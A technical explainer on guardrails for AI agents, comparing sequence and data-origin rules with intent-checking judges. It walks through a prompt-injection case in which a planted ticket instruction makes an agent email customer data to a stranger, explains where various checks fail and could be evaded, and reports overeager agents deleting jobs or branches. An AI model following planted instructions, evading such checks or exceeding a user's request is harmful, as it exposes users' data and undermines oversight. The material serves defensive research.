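# Rules on action sequences and checks of intent as guardrails for AI agents

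## Agents, tool calls and the two kinds of check

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It may read files, query a database, send email or move money, often with nobody watching each step. A guardrail is a component outside the agent that examines an action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Guardrails make two main kinds of check. A structural rule applies a fixed test to the type, order, arguments or data sources of the agent's actions, without judging their purpose. An intent check uses a judge, usually a second language model, to decide whether an action serves the user's task.

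Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time. A judge takes more compute and errs less predictably, but it can weigh circumstances that no rule-writer thought of. Developers have to decide how much to rely on each, and the decision has become more pressing as people stop approving actions by hand. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, a classifier has approved or blocked actions by default on four subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Manual approval returns after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

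### The loop and the point of interception

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and the scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The model on its own only writes text. To send an email, for example, it writes a request, and the scaffolding sends the email.

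Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle. The model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. It answers with text, tool calls or both. The software runs any calls and returns the results to the model, which then answers again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool call. Anthropic's example is a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Bigger jobs can take dozens of calls.

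A tool call is one such action, and consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. The trace is the ordered list of calls in one session. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) writes it as ⟨(t₁, p₁), …, (tₖ, pₖ)⟩, where tᵢ is the name of the tool at step i and pᵢ contains the values the agent passed to it. The trace doesn't include what the user asked for or what the agent read during the session.

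A guardrail sits between the request for a tool call and its execution. In Anthropic's software, a developer can attach a hook, a function that runs before the tool does. The hook can change the call's arguments, and it can return one of four decisions: allow, deny, ask or defer. "Defer" ends the turn so that the call can resume later. The model receives a denial as if it were the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A block therefore seldom ends the session, which lets an honest agent try again but also gives an attacker who has taken control of the agent another attempt.

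*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places its checker at the same point. The software treats each proposed call as untrusted data and looks up the relevant facts itself, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule that requires the customer's consent by claiming that the customer agreed. The guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the checker, so a tool that the agent can reach by another route is unprotected.

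### Two identical emails

Dang's example of an agent that needs a guardrail works in customer service and has three tools: `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. Suppose a support employee asks it to summarise ticket 4417 and send the summary to R. Hale, the accountant who handles the customer's refund claim. The agent makes three calls:

```
read_ticket(id=4417)
write_summary(id=4417)
send_email(to="r.hale@mail.example", subject="Ticket 4417", body=summary)
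```

In this version, the email serves the user. In a second version, the employee asks for the summary to go to the customer and mentions nobody else. Hale is a stranger who wants the customer's details and has slipped an instruction into a message attached to the ticket, telling whoever processes the ticket to send the summary to Hale's address. The agent reads the ticket and complies, producing a trace identical to the first.

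Hale's trick is a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in text the agent reads and intended to make it act for someone other than its user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. A direct injection arrives in the user's turn, for example when somebody types it into a company's public chatbot. An indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a file or Hale's ticket. The distinction is less clear when an attacker persuades an honest user to paste in a document containing an injection, because most defences treat whatever the user enters as trustworthy.

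*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Databases once had a similar problem with user input that ran as commands, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends deterministic limits on what the system can do. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports weaknesses in Salesforce's commercial agents that exposed customer records to attackers through prompt injection.

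### Three sources of harm

Agents can be misused by their own users as well as hijacked, like the one that wrote to Hale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "direct misuse" for cases in which an agent carries out a harmful task because its user asked for it. In the ticket office, for example, an employee might have the agent send a customer's file to the employee's private address. The paper cites results from the AgentHarm benchmark for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Given tools, the model completed 48–55% of harmful tasks with no special effort by the user, and 73% with stock prompts designed to defeat its refusals.

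An agent may also overstep when nobody hostile is involved. Anthropic gives several examples modelled on its incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. In another, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent set about deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Anthropic divides such cases into overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, and honest mistakes about what an action will affect. It also lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own. NIST likewise includes misaligned objectives among the risks from models that no attacker has interfered with.

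The source of harm affects which check can help. An intent check compares the agent's actions with the user's request, so it can catch a hijacked or overeager agent that departs from that request. It works poorly against a malicious user. If an employee asks the agent to email a file to a private address, the email matches the request. To stop it, the check must also consider something else, such as the company's policy. A rule that allows email only to addresses on the customer's account blocks the message no matter who asked for it.

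### What each kind of check reads and decides

Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, write rule-based guardrails as v = g(F(c)), where c is the context together with the proposed action, F extracts fixed features from it, such as tool names, keywords or permissions, and g turns those features into a verdict v. If F drops a fact, that fact cannot affect the verdict. Much of the argument over structural rules is about what F extracts, and the word "rule" is used for at least three different choices of F.

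The simplest rules restrict which types of call an agent may make, considering each call on its own. For example, the ticket agent may use `send_email` but not a tool that deletes accounts. Such a list is easy to write but misses many violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the example of a call to a permitted transfer tool with an amount above the policy's limit.

Under a sequence rule, whether a call is permitted depends on earlier calls in the trace. For example, `send_email` may run only after `write_summary`. In Dang's ticket agent example, a planted instruction makes the agent skip the summary and email an outsider straight after reading the ticket. Each call is valid by itself, but the attack is detectable because this order never occurs in normal work. Dang's system learns the permitted orders from records of harmless sessions, while in other systems people write them as temporal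 rules.

Rules on arguments and data sources restrict the values inside a call and where they come from. An argument rule might require the recipient to be on the customer's account. A data-source rule might require the recipient's address to come from the user's message and never from the text of a ticket. To enforce a data-source rule, software must label each value with its origin and keep that label attached as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to integrity models in classical computer security, in which a program that has read untrusted data can no longer authorise important actions.

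These differences get lost when a system combines all three and reports one result. Dang's system combines them, though it keeps its test of order separate from its test of arguments. When Sankar and colleagues tested five small and mid-sized models on a customer-service benchmark, their rules stopped 1,702 calls, some for more than one reason: 572 for missing authority, 551 for being malformed or unavailable, 411 for missing earlier steps and 313 for outright prohibitions. Order was a factor in about a quarter of the stopped calls, and 164 of those 411 broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The test had no attacker, so these counts cover ordinary errors and do not measure how much order matters against an attack. Still, they show that much of the effect of "rules on action sequences" can come from tests unrelated to sequence.

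An intent check differs from a sequence rule in both its inputs and the question it is used to answer. Zhou and colleagues describe judges that read the proposed action, the conversation and everything the agent has observed, then write out an analysis and a verdict. Anthropic's judge gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out the agent's own prose, which might persuade the judge to approve the action, and the tool results, which might contain an injection. When checking the second email to Hale, this judge would not see the planted instruction, but it would see the employee's request, which never mentions Hale, and that may be enough for it to flag the email.

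The table applies each check to the two emails.

| Check | What it reads | User asked for the email | Ticket asked for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may use `send_email` | Tool name | Allow | Allow |
| Email only after a summary | Order of tool names | Allow | Allow |
| Recipient must be on the customer's account | Address and account record | Block | Block |
| Recipient must come from the user's message | Origin of the address | Allow | Block |
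| Intent check | User's request and the calls | Allow | Block, if the judge is right |

For the first three checks, the two emails are surface twins, meaning a harmless and a harmful action that look the same to a given check. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, compares an upload of routine diagnostic data with an upload of stolen data and argues that no number of rules can separate such cases. That claim is too broad, because Yang locates the difference in the action's destination, content or scope, and some rules do read destinations. A rule or a judge fails on surface twins when it does not read the fact that separates them.

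Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, illustrate the point with an invented case. A user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a named group that includes an outside address, and the agent does so. Neither the request nor the trace shows that the address is there, so a judge that reads only those passes the email. A simple rule that looked up the group's members would catch it.

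Many working systems mix the two kinds of check, so "structural" and "intent" describe individual checks better than whole products. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, and a fixed enforcer then tests every call against it. Claude Code applies fixed rules first, to allow harmless actions such as reading files, and leaves the rest to the judge. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, a security framework that combines a detector for manipulative prompts, a check of the agent's actions against its stated goal and a scan of the code the agent writes.

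### Measuring a guardrail

Three measures recur in tests of guardrails. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check flags or blocks. The benign task failure rate, which Dang reports, is the share of harmless tasks that fail because the guardrail blocked a call they needed.

Suppose the ticket agent handles 100 harmless tickets with three calls each, and a guardrail wrongly blocks six of the 300 calls, each on a different ticket. The false positive rate is 6/300, or 2%. The agent finds another way to finish three of those six tickets. The other three fail, so the benign task failure rate is 3%. Testers also attempt 50 attacks, and four succeed, so the attack success rate is 8%.

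The two error rates can differ widely. If each call has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task of 40 calls has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of at least one wrong block. Whether those tasks fail depends on how well the agent recovers. Definitions of a false positive also vary. *AgentPolicyForge* counts a harmless call as one if the guard flags it, even if the call goes ahead.

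A low attack success rate doesn't show by itself that a guardrail is useful, since blocking every call would reduce the rate to zero. Sankar and colleagues also tested their rules on a benchmark of deliberate attacks, where direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guardrail and 5.9% with it. With the guardrail, success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the testers had given the agent permission to read records but not to change them. Success on harmless telecom tasks, which required no changes to records, stayed the same.

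## How rules over actions and sequences work

Structural rules differ in how much of a session they use. A scanner checks each tool call separately, while other designs keep the trace or a record of where each value came from. Someone has to supply that context and keep it correct when the agent's work changes.

### Scanning each call alone

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source guardrail that tests each call in three stages. The first stage collects the text in the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 pieces. Aegis treats a call that exceeds either limit as suspicious, because an attacker could otherwise hide text beyond it.

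The second stage compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories. Seven patterns target SQL injection, meaning database commands inserted into an input. Others target shell commands, sensitive files, phrases typical of prompt injections, and personal data. The third stage checks the call against policies written in JSON Schema, a standard format for specifying which values data may hold. Aegis blocks calls that violate a policy and allows those it rates as low or medium risk. For anything riskier, it pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides.

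In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of customer feedback, and a planted instruction makes the agent's database query include a command that would delete an audit log. A scanner can catch this because the danger is visible in the argument. It has more trouble with text that is dangerous only in some circumstances. Aegis made six errors on 500 harmless calls, all on legitimate queries that joined conditions with OR, a form that also appears in SQL injections. Its personal-data category includes email addresses, so Hale's address would match no matter who had asked for the email.

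Yuan and colleagues wrote the patterns. Operators can add policies by hand or describe them in English for a language model to translate. The patterns need little maintenance when the workflow changes, because they apply to any tool's arguments in any order. At worst, a harmless new query triggers a pattern and the operator adds an exception for that tool. New attack techniques take more work, because someone has to write a pattern for each one.

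Dang, who used Aegis as a baseline, says it also keeps a seven-day record of how often events occur, but Yuan and colleagues list behavioural profiling as future work. Even if Aegis does keep these counts, they don't show the order of events within a session.

### Writing down the permitted order

Take the rule "authenticate before reading account data". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for rules like this. It starts from simple statements about a single step, here `auth` (the agent authenticates the user) and `read` (the agent reads account data). It joins them with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", and adds four operators, which *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) lists as next, eventually, globally and until:

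- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

With these, the rule becomes:

```
(G ¬read) ∨ (¬read U auth)
```

The formula holds if the agent never reads account data, or if it reads none until it has authenticated the user. The trace `auth, read` meets the second condition, while `read, auth` meets neither. The first condition covers sessions with no authentication, such as one in which the agent only answers a question about opening hours. Such a session would fail the second condition because the until operator, U, requires `auth` to happen at some point.

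A trace breaks a rule that requires authentication before `read` at an identifiable moment. If the agent proposes `read` before authenticating anyone, a guardrail can stop the call, because no later action could repair the trace. Some rules have no such moment. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example G(search → F cite), which requires the agent to follow every search with a citation. While the session is still running, the agent may still add the citation, so the rule is not yet broken.

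The authentication formula also has a gap. It requires authentication but doesn't tie it to the data requested, so a user could log in to their own account and then ask for somebody else's data.

### Checking a rule while the model writes the call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, close that gap with rules that can refer to arguments, results and stored records. Their system is called Agent-C. In their retail example, the agent may look up an order only after it has looked up a user and got back the owner of that order. Leaving out a condition that the order exists, the rule has this logical form:

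```
∀t:  call(t) = get_order_details(o)
     ⇒  ∃t′ < t:  call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email
                  ∧ result(t′) = owner(o)
```

The agent may look up an order only if an earlier user lookup returned that order's owner. The tool's developer supplies the function that finds the owner, and that function can read the database but not change it.

Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks to return a camera, and the model immediately starts writing a call to `get_order_details`. Agent-C lets it write the tool's name and then the arguments, checking that each value has the right type. Once the arguments are complete, Agent-C fetches the facts used in the rule and adds the call to the trace. It then passes the trace and the rule to Z3, a constraint solver, which checks whether any assignment of values can make a set of formulas true. No assignment can in this case, because the order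 lookup is the first step and the rule requires another step before it.

When the solver finds a conflict, Agent-C deletes the text of the call back to the tool's name and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one. When the model then writes a call to `find_user_id_by_email`, the solver finds no conflict and the call goes ahead. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C stops and returns an error message to the model.

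The solver leaves future steps open, so a trace passes as long as some continuation could satisfy the rule. An agent that has opened a file and must close it later can therefore keep working. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and checks again. If the file is still open, the session ends in an error state.

Rewinding a half-written call requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and commercial providers don't expose all of them. With closed models, Agent-C waits for the whole call, checks it and prompts the model again if the call fails. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent lost about 18 tokens per run to rejected text with rewinding and about 257 with prompting again.

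Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the trace within the rules, assuming that no other process changes the records in the meantime. The value of that guarantee depends on how accurately the events in the trace reflect what happened. Some tasks in their tests require the user's explicit confirmation, so they added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval. A rule can verify that the agent called this tool, but not that the user agreed. The checker built by Sankar and colleagues looks up that kind of fact itself.

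Developers write Agent-C's rules, though a language model can help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, translated the retail policy from English into rules. These included some unnecessary checks but scored the same as the handwritten rules in tests with Qwen3-8B. Developers can reorder the workflow without revising the rules, as long as the same prerequisites apply. Adding a tool is riskier. The rule above names `get_order_details`, so it would not cover a second tool that returned the same data until somebody noticed the gap.

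AgentLTL tests its formulas directly against a trace of the agent's steps, without a solver. The trace records each step's tool name, arguments, result and position. When a rule covers "every file the agent reads", AgentLTL copies the rule for each file in the trace. Before a call runs, AgentLTL adds it to the trace and tests the rules that an unfinished trace can break. It tests the "eventually" rules at the end, when it also computes a compliance score, the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfied.

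Elkoussy and Perez tried two responses to a violation. In the first, the software blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it. This improved compliance for five of seven models, mostly the weaker ones. The second also blocks violations, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave the worst results for four of the seven models because it left them no chance to recover. Neither test included an attacker. The first response would be of little use against one, since a hijacked agent could just repeat the call.

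In those tests, the software generated the rules, including the order and number of calls, from one correct trace per task. These rules penalise a different but equally good way of reaching the same answer, so a new procedure needs a new reference trace. Developers can also write looser rules by hand.

### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers temporal rules in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's existing policy language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's earlier actions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Dogwood's logic is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that the operators carry time limits, and "first-order" means that rules can refer to values inside the tool calls.

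The LTL formula above looks forward from the start of a session. Dogwood looks back from the current request. In its syntax, the authentication rule might read:

```
permit (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"read_account",
        resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"authenticate"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.customerId: context.input.customerId
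  }
};
```

This permits `read_account` if, in the past hour, a call to `authenticate` succeeded and returned the same customer number as the one in the agent's current request. A second operator, `since`, can limit an approval to one use. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a transfer may go ahead only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. Other operators count earlier calls or add up their amounts.

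Rule-writers also have to choose which kind of event to match. AgentCore records a request when it authorises a call, a response when the tool succeeds and an error when the call fails or a policy denies it. InfoQ relays AWS's example of a $5,000 limit on transfers. If an agent issues three $2,000 transfers at once, a rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests stops the third. A rule that imposes a one-minute pause between transfers has to match responses instead. If it matched requests, each transfer's own request would trigger the pause, and the agent could never make a transfer.

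The history covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of transfers is not a security control against a caller who can reset the count by starting a new session. Requests must also pass through AgentCore's gateway, and AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that enforcement does not extend to targets in another account or region.

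AWS's customers write the rules or describe them in plain language for the service to translate. AWS says a gateway with a policy attached blocks everything by default, so a new tool is unusable until someone writes a permission for it. This is safer than how Agent-C handles new tools, but it takes more work. Customers can first run a temporal rule in a logging mode to see what it would have blocked. When they add or change a temporal rule on the live system, AgentCore ends the open sessions because their histories no longer fit the rules, and the agent must start again with an empty history.

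Automated reasoning tools can analyse a set of Cedar policies in AgentCore, but they don't support temporal conditions. AWS also limits customers to 25 temporal rules per policy engine, each with at most three temporal operators and a history of at most 24 hours.

### Learning the permitted order from harmless traces

The writer of a temporal rule must know in advance which orders of actions are dangerous. Dang's guardrail, Praetor, instead learns which orders are normal and blocks all others, an approach adapted from monitors that learned short sequences of Unix system calls. It builds a deterministic finite automaton from harmless traces. The automaton is a set of states and transitions, with at most one transition from each state for any given tool.

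A state consists of the name of the latest tool called and the names of up to three calls before it, so two `send_email` calls are different states if those preceding calls differ. Whenever one state follows another in a harmless trace, Praetor records a transition between them and stores the arguments of the call that caused it.

The ticket agent is small enough to compile by hand. Take two harmless traces, leaving out the emails' subjects and bodies:

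```
A: read_ticket(id=4401)
   write_summary(id=4401)
   send_email(to="billing@shop.example")

B: read_ticket(id=4402)
   read_ticket(id=4390)
   write_summary(id=4402)
```

In trace B, the employee wanted a summary of a ticket that referred to an older one, and didn't ask for an email. Both traces begin with `read_ticket` and nothing before it, so they share their first state after the start. The full automaton has six states:

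| State | Latest call | Calls before it | Permitted next calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | None | None | `read_ticket` → s₁ |
| s₁ | `read_ticket` | None | `write_summary` → s₂, `read_ticket` → s₄ |
| s₂ | `write_summary` | `read_ticket` | `send_email` → s₃ |
| s₃ | `send_email` | `read_ticket`, `write_summary` | None |
| s₄ | `read_ticket` | `read_ticket` | `write_summary` → s₅ |
| s₅ | `write_summary` | `read_ticket`, `read_ticket` | None |

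Each transition also has a guard, a test that the new call's arguments must pass. Praetor builds guards in three ways:

- **Numbers.** It takes the smallest and largest values seen and widens the range by 5% of each. The first transition saw tickets 4401 and 4402, so it accepts anything from 4180.95 to 4622.1.
- **Strings.** A small language model converts each text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Praetor averages the lists it has seen and accepts a new text if it lies close enough to that average. The permitted distance is the largest one in the harmless traces plus 0.05.
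- **Categories.** It accepts only values that it has already seen. It treats strings in the same way when their names match a list of sensitive parameters, such as names ending in `_path`.

In this example, the operator has put `to` on the sensitive list, and an employee asks the agent to email a summary of ticket 4417 to the billing department. The agent reads the ticket (s₀ to s₁), writes the summary (s₁ to s₂) and sends the email (s₂ to s₃). All three calls go ahead because the ticket number is within range and Praetor has encountered the address before.

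In the attack from Dang's example, the agent skips the summary and tries to email an outsider. Reading the ticket puts the agent in s₁, which has no transition for `send_email`, so Praetor blocks the call whatever the address. The agent stays in s₁ and can still write the summary.

The two emails to Hale follow the permitted order, so the verdict depends on the guard. Hale's address is new, so Praetor blocks both emails, including the one the employee asked for. If an operator approves the address, both will pass. The automaton also stops a harmless agent that reads two tickets, writes a summary and emails it to billing, because trace B ended at s₅ and no transition leaves that state. If Praetor treats ticket numbers as ordinary numbers, it will block the agent's first call once the office reaches ticket 4623.

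Larger collections of traces reduce such errors, but they also contain rare sequences, which Praetor prunes. Because a guard built from one or two examples is unreliable, Praetor deletes any state with fewer than three recorded departures, then repeats the test on the remaining states. The hand-made automaton omits pruning because two traces are too few. Taken literally, the pruning procedure would also delete the last state of every workflow, which has no departures, then the state before it, and so on back to the start unless a loop intervened. A working version must exempt calls that end a session.

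For an agent with 15 tools, Praetor built an automaton with 450 states and 620 transitions from 500 harmless traces. Each state permits fewer than 1.4 next tools on average, so the automaton is very restrictive at each step. But a state covers only the current call and the three before it, so Praetor cannot enforce "send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file" over a long session, though a temporal rule could. When Dang tried longer histories, the benign task failure rate rose from 2.0% with three earlier calls to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five, because longer histories divide the same traces among more states and pruning then removes more of them.

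People don't write Praetor's transitions by hand, but they do have to guarantee that the traces it learns from are harmless. An attacker who could influence the traces could make Praetor accept an attack, so Dang recommends collecting them in an isolated test environment. People also have to review calls that Praetor blocks because the workflow has changed. If a reviewer approves one, the next scheduled update adds the new sequence.

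Dang simulated a large change by replacing a fifth of the agent's tools. With the old automaton, 24.0% of harmless tasks failed, and this fell to 3.8% after reviewers approved 350 sequences. Dang estimates that the review takes 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence. That seems quick for deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is safe, and a reviewer who hurries may approve an attack, which the automaton would then allow.

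### Rules on privileges and the origin of data

Of the three remaining systems, Progent controls what the agent may do with each tool, while CaMeL and FIDES track where the data in a call came from. The order of calls matters less in all three.

*Progent* (Shi et al., 2025) describes a language for granting an agent only the privileges its task needs. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. For the ticket agent, one rule might allow `send_email` only to addresses at `shop.example`, and another might allow `read_ticket` only for ticket 4417. Progent checks each call against the rules and refuses any they do not permit.

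Developers can write general rules that apply to every session, and a language model can write rules for a single task from the user's request. Kamath and colleagues note that Progent also lets a model rewrite the rules while the agent works. Having a model write the rules helps when a workflow changes, because the new request produces new rules. But if the model bases its revisions on text that the agent has read, an attacker who wrote that text could influence the rules.

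*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program for the whole task. The second extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise ticket 4417 and send the summary to the customer. The first model writes a program that reads the ticket, has the second model find the customer's address in it, writes the summary and sends the email. Hale's planted instruction can't add a step, because the program was written before the ticket was read. It could still cause the second model to return Hale's address as the customer's. But the interpreter has labelled that address as coming from the ticket,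 and a rule that recipients must come from the user's message blocks the email.

The rule would also stop an email to the customer's real address if the agent had found that address in the ticket. The developer could declare the account record trustworthy and have the agent take addresses from it, or have the system ask the employee. Tasks such as "do whatever this ticket asks" are harder for CaMeL because the first model cannot plan steps that depend on text it never sees.

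*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, in which a single planning model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last. FIDES gives data an integrity label, which records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read the data. Anything computed from several inputs takes the strictest label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted account record and an untrusted ticket is untrusted.

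The labels also apply to the planning model's conversation. Once the model has read an untrusted ticket, a rule can block calls with serious consequences, as in the classical integrity models. Used alone, such a rule would disable many agents as soon as they read untrusted text. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a separate model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question.

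Confidentiality labels have difficulty with attacks that break no confidentiality rule, such as an instruction to delete a file, but integrity labels let a rule block a deletion that the model chose after reading untrusted text. Dang's objection that systems like FIDES struggle with such attacks therefore applies only to the confidentiality labels. Dang's stronger objection is that FIDES needs deep changes to the agent's internal loop. Praetor can sit at the point where calls leave the agent, but FIDES and CaMeL must also control what the model sees.

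All three systems are structural, although they use more than the order of calls. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, F may now extract labels as well as arguments, but g is still a fixed test. If an employee tells the agent to email a customer's file to a private address, the address counts as trusted because the employee typed it, so a rule on the address's origin doesn't stop the email. In Progent and CaMeL, purpose matters when a model turns the user's request into rules or a program, but no component later judges what each call is for.

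In CaMeL and FIDES, developers decide which sources to trust and what each tool requires of its inputs. They don't have to change those decisions when the agent takes its steps in a new order. But each new data source needs a label, and if a developer marks a folder as trusted when outsiders can upload files to it, both systems will treat an attacker's text as trusted.

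## How checks of purpose work

An intent check judges the purpose of each call, which the rules described so far do not. A guardrail cannot observe purpose, so it has to infer it from evidence. Designers disagree about which evidence to use and what "intent" means.

### Four meanings of intent

Many intent checks treat the user's stated task as the user's intent. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes Task Shield, which compares each proposed call with the user's request and blocks calls that don't contribute to it. The check relies on the user's own message, which an attacker cannot change by planting text in a ticket. But users leave a lot unsaid. *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

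Intent can also mean the agent's plan, which a guardrail may infer from what a well-behaved agent would probably do next. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system that predicts at each step which tools the agent is likely to use. The system can then compare the next call with this prediction, which doesn't itself restrict the agent.

A third meaning is the source of the instruction the agent is following. If a call's tool or one of its arguments departs from the prediction, the system in *ActGuard* looks for outside text that could have caused the departure. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's call with those of a shadow agent, a parallel run that serves as the baseline. If the shadow agent made an equivalent call, the judge must allow the agent's call, even if it seems to make little sense for the task. This works only if the injection doesn't also influence the shadow agent.

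Finally, intent can mean the likely effect of an action, which a judge infers from what data is involved, where it is going and how much of it there is. Yang mostly uses "intent" in this sense.

These meanings can lead to different verdicts. The second email to Hale departs from the employee's request, follows an instruction that came from the ticket, and gives a stranger a customer's details, all of which count against it. The agent's plan might not, because an agent that has accepted Hale's instruction plans to write to Hale. If a dishonest employee asks the agent to email a private address, the request, the plan and the source of the instruction all support the email, and only its effect gives the judge a reason to object.

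### From action to verdict

Zhou and colleagues describe a judge's work with two expressions, given here without the subscripts for time:

```
c = (τ, a)
G(T(c)) = (φ, v)
```

Here a is the proposed call and τ is the trajectory, which consists of the user's task, everything the agent has read, its memory and its earlier actions. The template T combines this material with the judge's instructions. The judge, G, writes an analysis φ and then a verdict v.

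When the ticket agent proposes an email, the software holds the call and fills in the template. The judge might write that the employee asked for an email to the customer, but the recipient is somebody else and nothing in the request explains the difference. It then writes "block", and the software extracts this verdict from the answer and enforces it. Some guardrails instead use a classifier that returns only a harm score, and the software blocks the call if the score exceeds a threshold.

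A judge's verdicts depend on its template as much as a rule's results depend on the choice of features. The next table shows the likely verdicts on the two emails to Hale. In the first case, the employee's message contains Hale's address. In the second, the employee asked the agent to email the customer.

| What the judge reads | Employee asked for Hale | Ticket asked for Hale |
|---|---|---|
| The email alone | Same verdict on both | Same verdict on both |
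| User's request and tool names | Allow | Allow |
| User's request and the full call | Allow | Block |
| User's request, the full call and the ticket | Allow | Block, unless the ticket's text misleads the judge |

A judge given only tool names allows the second email because the employee did ask for an email. If the judge is also given the address, it can detect that the email is going to the wrong person. The ticket's text would show why, but it also contains Hale's instruction.

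### Training the agent to check itself

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, build a task-alignment check into the agent. It is not a guardrail in the strict sense, since no outside component examines the call, but it states the test unusually precisely. After reading a tool's result and before making its next calls, the agent writes reasoning that should meet two conditions:

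- It identifies anything in the latest result that tries to redirect the agent from the user's task.
- It justifies the planned calls from the user's task alone, independently of any instructions in the material the agent has read.

When the agent handles Hale's ticket, it should note that the text contains an instruction to email Hale, and that a request to email the customer gives it no reason to follow that instruction.

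To train this habit, He and colleagues first have an attacker model write injections, with a bonus for methods its earlier attacks didn't use. They then train the agent on the injections that worked. The agent earns separate rewards for not completing the injected task, for completing the user's task and for reasoning that meets the two conditions. A judge scores the reasoning only during training.

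A preliminary comparison tested Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on attacks with and without the reasoning. Fixed attacks from families absent from the training data succeeded 19.6% of the time against the model trained without the reasoning and 4.2% against the one trained with it. Including the reasoning also raised success on harmless tasks from 49.5% to 54.6%, though this was still below the original model's 61.9%.

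The fully trained agent still failed in two ways. One was that, in some successful attacks, it wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. This can happen because the training rewards the outcome of the whole session, and nothing forces the agent's tool calls to match its reasoning. An outside guardrail avoids this failure because software enforces the judge's verdict.

In other sessions, the agent rejected data that it needed for the user's task. He et al. attribute both failures to rewards that are too coarse. The second condition may also contribute to the rejections. Like CaMeL's rule on recipients, it could exclude a customer's real address if that address appears only in the ticket.

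### Learned patterns first, then a judge

Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues' system, uses a judge only when records of earlier behaviour aren't enough to decide. Like Praetor, it learns from traces, but it needs traces of attacks as well as harmless ones. It lets the agent read data freely and checks only calls that change something or send something out, such as `send_email`.

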